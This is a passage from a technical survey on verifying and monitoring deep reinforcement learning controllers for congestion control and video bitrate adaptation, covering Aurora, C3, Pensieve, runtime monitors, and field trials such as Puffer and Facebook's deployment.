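Training starts from random weights, so each run gives a different policy. A designer can therefore train many policies and keep a good one instead of repairing a faulty one. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) introduced selection by agreement. As described in the section on heavy packet loss, this method discarded all nine weak agents from a set of 16 Aurora agents.

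The method has four steps:

1. Train several networks that differ only in their random starting point, and keep those with a high reward.
2. For each pair, use a verifier and a binary search to find how far their outputs can differ on any input in the chosen range.
3. Give each network a score, the average of this maximum difference over all its pairs.
4. Remove the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate the rest, and repeat until the scores are similar.

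In the Aurora experiment, the first four agents removed were the four that later performed worst in simulation, and the best of the 16 was among the three that remained. All three were among the seven good agents, which would happen about 6% of the time if three were picked at random. The removed agents also did badly when Amir and colleagues drew the test conditions from other probability distributions. On Cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the method also kept three of 16 networks. All three were among the five that could handle a longer track than the one used in training, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

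They also replaced the verifier with a gradient search, which starts from an input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the disagreement. The search is faster, but it doesn't check the whole range of inputs as the verifier does, and it can stop before it reaches the largest difference. It often underestimated the disagreement, and in most cases they kept networks that generalised poorly and that they had removed when using the verifier.

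Agents that agree can still be wrong, because they all learn from the same simulator and the same reward and so may share a fault. If every Aurora agent slowed down on a clear link, they would agree closely there and the selection would not remove the fault. Checking the remaining agents against hand-picked requirements would expose it. The method takes a moderate amount of computation for networks as small as Aurora's, but the designer still has to train a large group of agents.

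### A verifier inside the training loop

C3, which a later version of the paper calls Canopy, runs a verifier at every training step and includes the result in the reward. Yang and colleagues built it on Orca. In Orca, CUBIC computes a congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once, and the learned policy multiplies the window by a factor between one quarter and four.

This freedom sometimes hurts Orca's performance. In one test on an emulated link with little delay, CUBIC computed a window above 100, but the policy repeatedly cut it to below 50, which left much of the link unused. This fault resembles the one whiRL found in Aurora on clear links, but Orca's occurred while traffic was flowing through an emulated network, so the states were certainly reachable.

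C3 checks two kinds of requirement:

- Performance: if all recent queueing delays lie in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow, and if they all lie in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
- Robustness: an error of up to 5% in the measurements must not change the window by more than 1%.

The verifier works out output ranges layer by layer, as in the first hand calculation with the toy network. This is fast but imprecise. If one neuron outputs *x* and another outputs −*x*, their sum is always 0, but for *x* between 0 and 1 the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to −½ to ½. C3 splits the input range into 5 slices during training and 50 for the final evaluation.

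C3 scores a policy by the share of its calculated output range that meets the requirement. For example, if the window must not grow and its change lies between −30 and +10 packets, three quarters of the range is acceptable and the score is 0.75. A plain yes or no would make a poor reward, because early in training the answer would nearly always be no. C3's score has a weight of 25% in the total reward, and Orca's ordinary reward has 75%. However, the score is zero whenever the whole range is unacceptable, so a policy that is nearly right scores no higher than one that is far off.

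The table shows what share of the 50 slices the verifier could certify on average, and at what share of the time steps it could certify all 50:

| Requirement | Slices, Orca | Slices, C3 | Complete steps, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: the window must not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: the window must not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

A separately trained C3 model had a complete robustness certificate at 44% to 70% of the steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. C3 would still fail an acceptance test that requires a proof for every state. The remaining steps may still be robust, because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones.

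Each certificate also covers fewer inputs than an UNSAT answer from whiRL. For the performance requirement, only the delays vary over a range, while throughput, loss and the other inputs keep the values measured at that moment. The percentages therefore describe the states that occurred in 22 test traces, 18 of them artificial, not the whole input space.

### The price in performance and training time

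Yang and colleagues found that on links with small buffers, C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's, and C3 used slightly more of the link. With large buffers, this delay was 29% to 78% lower, but C3 used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca on links with highly variable capacity. When the measured delay had random errors of up to 5%, Orca's link use fell by up to 18%, while the link use of the C3 model trained for robustness fell by at most 2%.

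Giving the verifier more weight makes the policy more cautious. Raising the weight from 25% to 50% cut delays by a further 32% and link use by 8.2%. At 75%, the reductions were 42% and 10.1%. A designer has to decide how much bandwidth to give up for stronger certificates.

Training also slows down. Orca alone completed 29.6 epochs per second, while C3 completed 6.2 with five slices and 3.4 with ten. At these rates, a round of 50,000 epochs takes about 28 minutes for Orca and 2 hours 15 minutes for C3 with five slices. The calculation is fast enough to run at every step only because it is much less precise than a full solver.

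It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the verifier. C3's extra reward favours a particular reaction to delay, and a designer could reward the same reaction in the observed states without calculating any ranges. Yang and colleagues compare C3 with Orca and three hand-written protocols, but not with a version of Orca trained this way. C3 with a single slice had 1.88 times the delay of C3 with five, which is some evidence that precision matters.

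C3 certifies only one decision at a time. On a link with little delay, the window must not shrink but need not grow, so a sender that keeps the same small window forever meets the requirement. Aurora's property 1 was written to exclude this behavior. Yang and colleagues say that C3 does not support requirements on sequences of decisions because checking them would need a transition relation for the environment, which usually rests on strong assumptions.

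## From the checked network to the running system

A solver's verdict applies to one network and one rule for turning its outputs into actions. The deployed system may run a different network, choose actions differently, or contain code that changes the network's decisions. Any of these differences can make a reported violation harmless or invalidate a proof.

Eliyahu and colleagues ask readers to take their negative results "with a grain of salt" for three reasons. They checked variants of the three controllers, some of the systems already include "sanity checks" that override the network, and the results depend on the data and the length of training. They add that they are not claiming the controllers could never meet the requirements. Kazak and colleagues gave the last two reasons in 2019 but not the first, although they had retrained Custard with different activation functions. Both papers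 apply these caveats only to the violations they found, but a proof about a variant is no more certain to hold for the original controller than a violation is.

### Similar rewards, different networks

The original Aurora and Custard networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(*x*), which is a smooth curve. Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, so both teams replaced tanh with ReLU and retrained the networks. They report rewards similar to the originals'. Zangooei and colleagues still made the same replacement in 2026.

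Similar rewards are weak evidence that two networks have the same faults, because the reward is an average and the requirements concern rare states. On the 500-packet-per-second link from the earlier example, sending at a tenth of the capacity loses 4,500 of the 4,950 points available per step. If a policy makes this mistake once in a thousand steps, its average reward falls by 4.5 points, or less than 0.1%. Two training runs of the same network could easily differ by more than that. The two Pensieve networks in the diffRL study had nearly identical reward curves, but the solvers returned different verdicts on them.

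Replacing Aurora's tanh neurons with ReLUs matters most in extreme states. A tanh neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, so the original network's output levels off as an input grows, while a ReLU network's output can keep rising or falling linearly. The two networks may behave almost alike within the range of the training data, but the heavy-loss requirements set no upper limit on the sending ratio, so they include states far outside that range.

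A violation found in the checked network is easy to test on the original. The solver returns the complete input, so anyone with the original network can run it on that input and see whether the output is also wrong. Eliyahu and colleagues do not report doing this. A wrong output would show that the original has the fault too, but a correct one would not rule it out, because the original may still fail on a slightly different input. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so it has to be repeated on the original network.

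The 2019 results for Pensieve and DeepRM do not have this problem, because Kazak and colleagues used the models the designers had released. The 55 cases in which Pensieve dropped from the highest bitrate to the lowest are therefore faults in a network that others could download and use.

### Random choices

Pensieve and DeepRM produce a probability for each option. The last step of such a network is usually the softmax function, which turns the output values *L*₁, *L*₂, … into probabilities:

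*p*ᵢ = exp(*L*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*L*ₜ)

The softmax always gives the highest probability to the option with the highest value, so a verifier that checks only which option comes first can ignore it. But the verdict is then the same whether the top one of Pensieve's six options has a probability of 99% or barely 17%.

Whether a player draws its choices at random or always takes the one with the top value matters a great deal over a series of decisions. whiRL found a video in which Pensieve chooses the lowest bitrate eight times in a row. If each choice has a probability of 90%, a player that draws at random repeats the series 43% of the time. At 50% per choice, it does so 0.4% of the time. Random choice can also weaken a proof. A network may never give the highest bitrate the top value on a slow link but still give it a probability of 10%, and the player then has a 57% chance of picking it at least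 once in eight decisions.

Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can keep a poorly trained agent from getting stuck. For example, if DeepRM gives waiting the highest probability but gives a queued job 5%, the job starts after 20 decisions on average instead of waiting indefinitely.

Aurora would gain much less from random sampling. Suppose its output on an idle link is always −0.1 and the sender draws each action from a normal distribution around that value, with the standard deviation of 0.5 that Zangooei and colleagues use. About 42% of decisions would raise the rate. But an increase on an idle link leaves the measurements unchanged, so the output stays at −0.1 and the rate keeps drifting down. After 278 decisions the rate has typically halved, and the chance that it is higher than at the start is less than one in a thousand. Sampling gets a controller out of a bad state only if a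 single different action leads to a state in which the policy behaves better.

The sources disagree about whether Aurora chooses its actions at random. Eliyahu and colleagues list it among the deterministic systems, while Zangooei and colleagues describe a sender that samples its actions. Both could be right if Aurora samples only during training.

Eliyahu and colleagues defend checking deterministic policies by pointing out that every Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy. That theorem assumes that the policy receives the full state. Aurora does not receive the link's capacity, and with incomplete information a random policy can be better. For example, a person looking for a hidden door may not know whether it is on the left or the right, and may forget every attempt. Under a deterministic policy they would try the same side every time, and would never find the door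 if it were on the other side. If they tossed a coin before each attempt, they would find it in two attempts on average.

### What verifiers can handle now

Zangooei and colleagues write that solver support for functions such as tanh "continues to improve" and cite recent work on α,β-CROWN. These solvers enclose the curve between two straight lines over the range of inputs a neuron can receive. For inputs between 0 and 1, the lines can be up to about 0.09 apart. Splitting the range in half and drawing new lines for each half shrinks the largest gap to about 0.02. An UNSAT answer is valid for the real curve because the lines enclose it. If the gap is too wide to settle the query, the solver has to split further and may run out of time. Checking Aurora's original network on single decisions therefore looks feasible today, although diffRL does not attempt it.

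They describe random choice among discrete options as an open problem, because the softmax is not made of straight pieces. Part of the problem has a simple solution, however. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between the two output values:

*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ = exp(*L*ᵢ − *L*ⱼ)

If the right option's value exceeds each of the other five by at least 6.21, its probability is at least 99%. Marabou can already check this condition because it is a set of linear comparisons. If Aurora draws its actions with a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of −1 or less means that the sender raises its rate by mistake at most 2.3% of the time. This condition is also linear.

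These conditions cover one decision. A proof about a series of random decisions has to track how the probabilities combine from state to state. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability that a run reaches a bad state, but leave it to future work.

### Rules that override the network

A counterexample can also tell an operator where to add a rule. For Aurora, such a rule might say that if the history is clear and the network's output *a* is below 1, the sender uses 1 instead. The final action *f* is then

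- *f* = 1 + ReLU(*a* − 1) if the history is clear
- *f* = *a* otherwise

Both cases are piecewise linear, so the rule can be encoded in a Marabou query. Eliyahu and colleagues say that whiRL could check whole systems if the user writes the override rules into the transition relation, so that the next state depends on *f* rather than *a*. The conditions for good and bad states must also refer to *f*. Otherwise the solver would report a violation whenever the network is wrong, even if the rule corrects the error.

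With this rule, the requirement to speed up eventually on a clear link holds automatically, since *f* is never below 1 on a clear history. But a single lost packet ends the clear history, and the network alone then sets the rate. The rule also multiplies the rate by ten within 94 decisions, or about five seconds, if the link stays clear that long. When the sender then exceeds the link's capacity, the network receives a window in which the oldest measurements show a clear link and the newest show congestion. None of the four published Aurora requirements covers such a window, so the operator would need new queries about the network and the rule together.

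A rule can also spoil a correct decision. Suppose a video player limits each change to one bitrate level to avoid visible jumps in quality. If the link collapses and the network rightly chooses 300 kbps after a chunk at 4,300 kbps, the player requests 2,850 kbps instead. It needs five decisions to reach 300 kbps and may stall during each one. A proof that the network chooses the lowest bitrate would still be correct, but it would not describe the bitrate the viewer gets.

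### Monitoring a policy in service

An override rule covers only situations that someone has foreseen. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) proposed a more general safeguard, which estimates during operation whether the policy's decisions are still reliable and switches to a simple hand-written algorithm if they are not. The paper tested this on Pensieve, using a fallback algorithm that chooses the bitrate mainly from how much video the buffer holds.

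They compared three warning signals:

| Signal | Cause of an alarm | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | recent throughput looks unlike the training data | under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms |
| Agent ensemble | five separately trained policies disagree | about 8 hours per policy | 3 ms |
| Value ensemble | five forecasts of the policy's future reward disagree | about 4 hours per forecast | 4 ms |

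The novelty detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data and classifies anything outside it as unfamiliar. Its inputs are averages and standard deviations of recent throughput. The player switches to the fallback only after three unfamiliar results in a row. For each of the two ensembles, Rotman and colleagues discarded the two outputs furthest from the average and measured how much the disagreement among the other three varied over five decisions.

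They used six sets of network data, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. When the training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat the buffer-based algorithm every time. The monitored versions scored between the two, because false alarms sometimes caused a switch to the weaker algorithm. The team tuned all three monitors to lose the same amount of performance on familiar data, so that the comparison on unfamiliar data would be fair.

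That comparison covered the 30 combinations in which the training and test data came from different sets. Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based algorithm, and in some cases worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three monitors improved its average, median and worst scores. Novelty detection had the highest average and the highest minimum, while the value ensemble had the highest single score. The agent ensemble was clearly the weakest, with an average still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect this is because good policies can differ even under familiar conditions, which forces the designer to set a high threshold for alarms. Disagreement between agents worked much better for choosing among trained Aurora agents before deployment.

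Unlike verification, a monitor needs no list of requirements, so it can respond to conditions that nobody thought of. It can also react when a network changes after the check. But it responds only to unfamiliar data, so it can miss mistakes that a policy makes under familiar conditions. In the 2019 counterexamples, Pensieve drops to the lowest quality for the last chunk after a series of fast downloads. Steady, high throughput may look normal to a novelty detector whose input includes neither the buffer level nor the number of chunks left.

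Monitors also need time to collect data before they can act. With the settings for recorded data, the detector combines five successive ten-download averages, so its first complete sample needs 14 downloads and its third needs 16. The short videos in which whiRL's Pensieve stays at the lowest bitrate have at most nine chunks, so they would end before the monitor could switch. Verification can find such a fault before any viewer sees it, but only if someone has written down the requirement.

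Verification and runtime monitoring could be combined. If a monitor accepts only states within certain limits, the verifier needs to check the network only within those limits, and the designer checks the fallback for all other states. This would suit a monitor that compares each input with a lower and an upper bound, because the bounds are linear. The proof would still not cover decisions the network makes outside the limits before the monitor switches to the fallback. Neither Rotman and colleagues nor Eliyahu and colleagues tried this combination.

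### Designing a controller for verification

Based on their case studies, both Hebrew University teams recommend that designers use piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, which most verifiers support. The experience with Aurora and Custard suggests that this reduces reward only slightly. Designers get the full benefit only if they also deploy the ReLU network, so that the network they verified is the one that runs.

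Pensieve's designers could follow the advice against interdependent inputs by dropping either the throughputs or the download times. The policy could then no longer work out the size of each past chunk, which is its throughput multiplied by its download time. That is probably a small loss, since the sizes of past chunks matter little for the next choice.

Kazak and colleagues also advise leaving out inputs that have no bearing on the decision, such as DeepRM's colours. A grid with 1 for each unit in use and 0 for each free one would be enough for the scheduler. Removing irrelevant inputs improves the controller and makes it easier to check, because a network cannot react wrongly to an input it doesn't receive. Kazak and colleagues also prefer continuous inputs to discrete ones. Pensieve's last bitrate, for example, has six possible values, so the user must either run a query for each or allow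 the solver to use bitrates that do not exist.

Shorter histories also help. Zangooei and colleagues used a history of three steps because, according to them, two steps performed about as well as ten in the original Aurora work.

Easier verification justifies removing an input only if the policy can do without it. Leaving the sending rate out of Aurora's inputs makes the queries smaller, but it also prevents the policy from detecting a falling rate. Eliyahu and colleagues accept that the inputs must contain enough information for good decisions.

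### Trials with real viewers

Field trials test the whole system, including the network, its rules and the Internet. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in situ*, ran a public website called Puffer that streams live television and assigns each session at random to one of several bitrate algorithms. Viewers did not know which one they had. The main analysis covers 458,801 streams from 2019:

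| Algorithm | Type | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | hand-written control, learned predictor | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |
| Buffer-based | hand-written | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| MPC-HM | hand-written | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
| Pensieve | learned in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | hand-written | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |

SSIM measures how closely the compressed picture matches the original. Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer-based algorithm but delivered lower quality. The difference in stalls is probably too small to distinguish from chance, since Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of video per algorithm would not be enough to detect a 20% improvement. They conclude that Pensieve did not outperform the buffer-based algorithm, despite the gains its designers had measured in their own tests.

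Pensieve's low quality and few stalls in the trial are consistent with too much caution on good links, the fault whiRL found, but do not confirm it. Pensieve's reward counts bitrate, while the other algorithms optimized SSIM directly, which may explain the lower quality. The hand-written RobustMPC-HM had lower quality and fewer stalls than Pensieve.

The neural network also differed from the ones that were checked, so none of the verification studies' results apply to the policy that Puffer's viewers used. Yan and colleagues trained six versions of Pensieve's multi-video model on the advice of its designers and picked one after manual tests on a few real networks. Puffer offers ten versions of each chunk and uses two-second chunks, whereas the Pensieve that Amir and colleagues checked had six bitrates and four-second chunks.

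Fugu, designed by Yan and colleagues, did better while relying less on learning. Its neural network only predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and a conventional algorithm uses the predictions to choose the bitrate. The network learned from Puffer's own traffic, so the team could compare each prediction with the actual download time. Pensieve's bitrate choices have no known right answers to compare with, which makes its requirements hard to write.

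At first the team retrained Fugu every day, but they also kept a copy from February 2019 in service without further training. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17% and cut the time spent stalled by 4.17%. A proof covers one set of weights, so an operator who gives up such small gains could verify a network once and leave it in place for years. The result comes from a single service and a network that makes predictions, so it may not hold for a policy such as Aurora.

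Facebook tested a learned bitrate controller on a much larger scale. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a week-long worldwide trial with more than 30 million viewing sessions. The new controller raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with Facebook's existing algorithm. On poor connections, it raised the bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%. Facebook trained the controller in a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 recordings from real viewing sessions.

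The controller that served these viewers was a linear function of throughput and buffer level, not a neural network. Mao and colleagues noticed that the trained policy behaved almost linearly, so they deployed a linear approximation of it. They say they did this to make the controller safer and easier to understand, and that engineers could understand it well enough to verify it. The approximation made the stall rate 0.8% worse, and the improvement that remained in the trial was half that size.

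Many requirements on a linear formula can be checked without a solver. If the weight on throughput is positive, higher throughput can never lower the result, whatever the other inputs are. diffRL could not prove this for Pensieve, even with a tolerance of several bitrate levels. The policy that Facebook trained also happened to follow much of the design advice, because its only inputs were a throughput prediction, the buffer level and the sizes of the next chunk.

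Facebook's engineers made the policy simple enough to check by reading it, while the verification studies kept the neural network and checked it with a solver. The four tools from Verily to diffRL were tested on networks from the controllers' designers or from research training runs, and none of these networks was taken from a live service.
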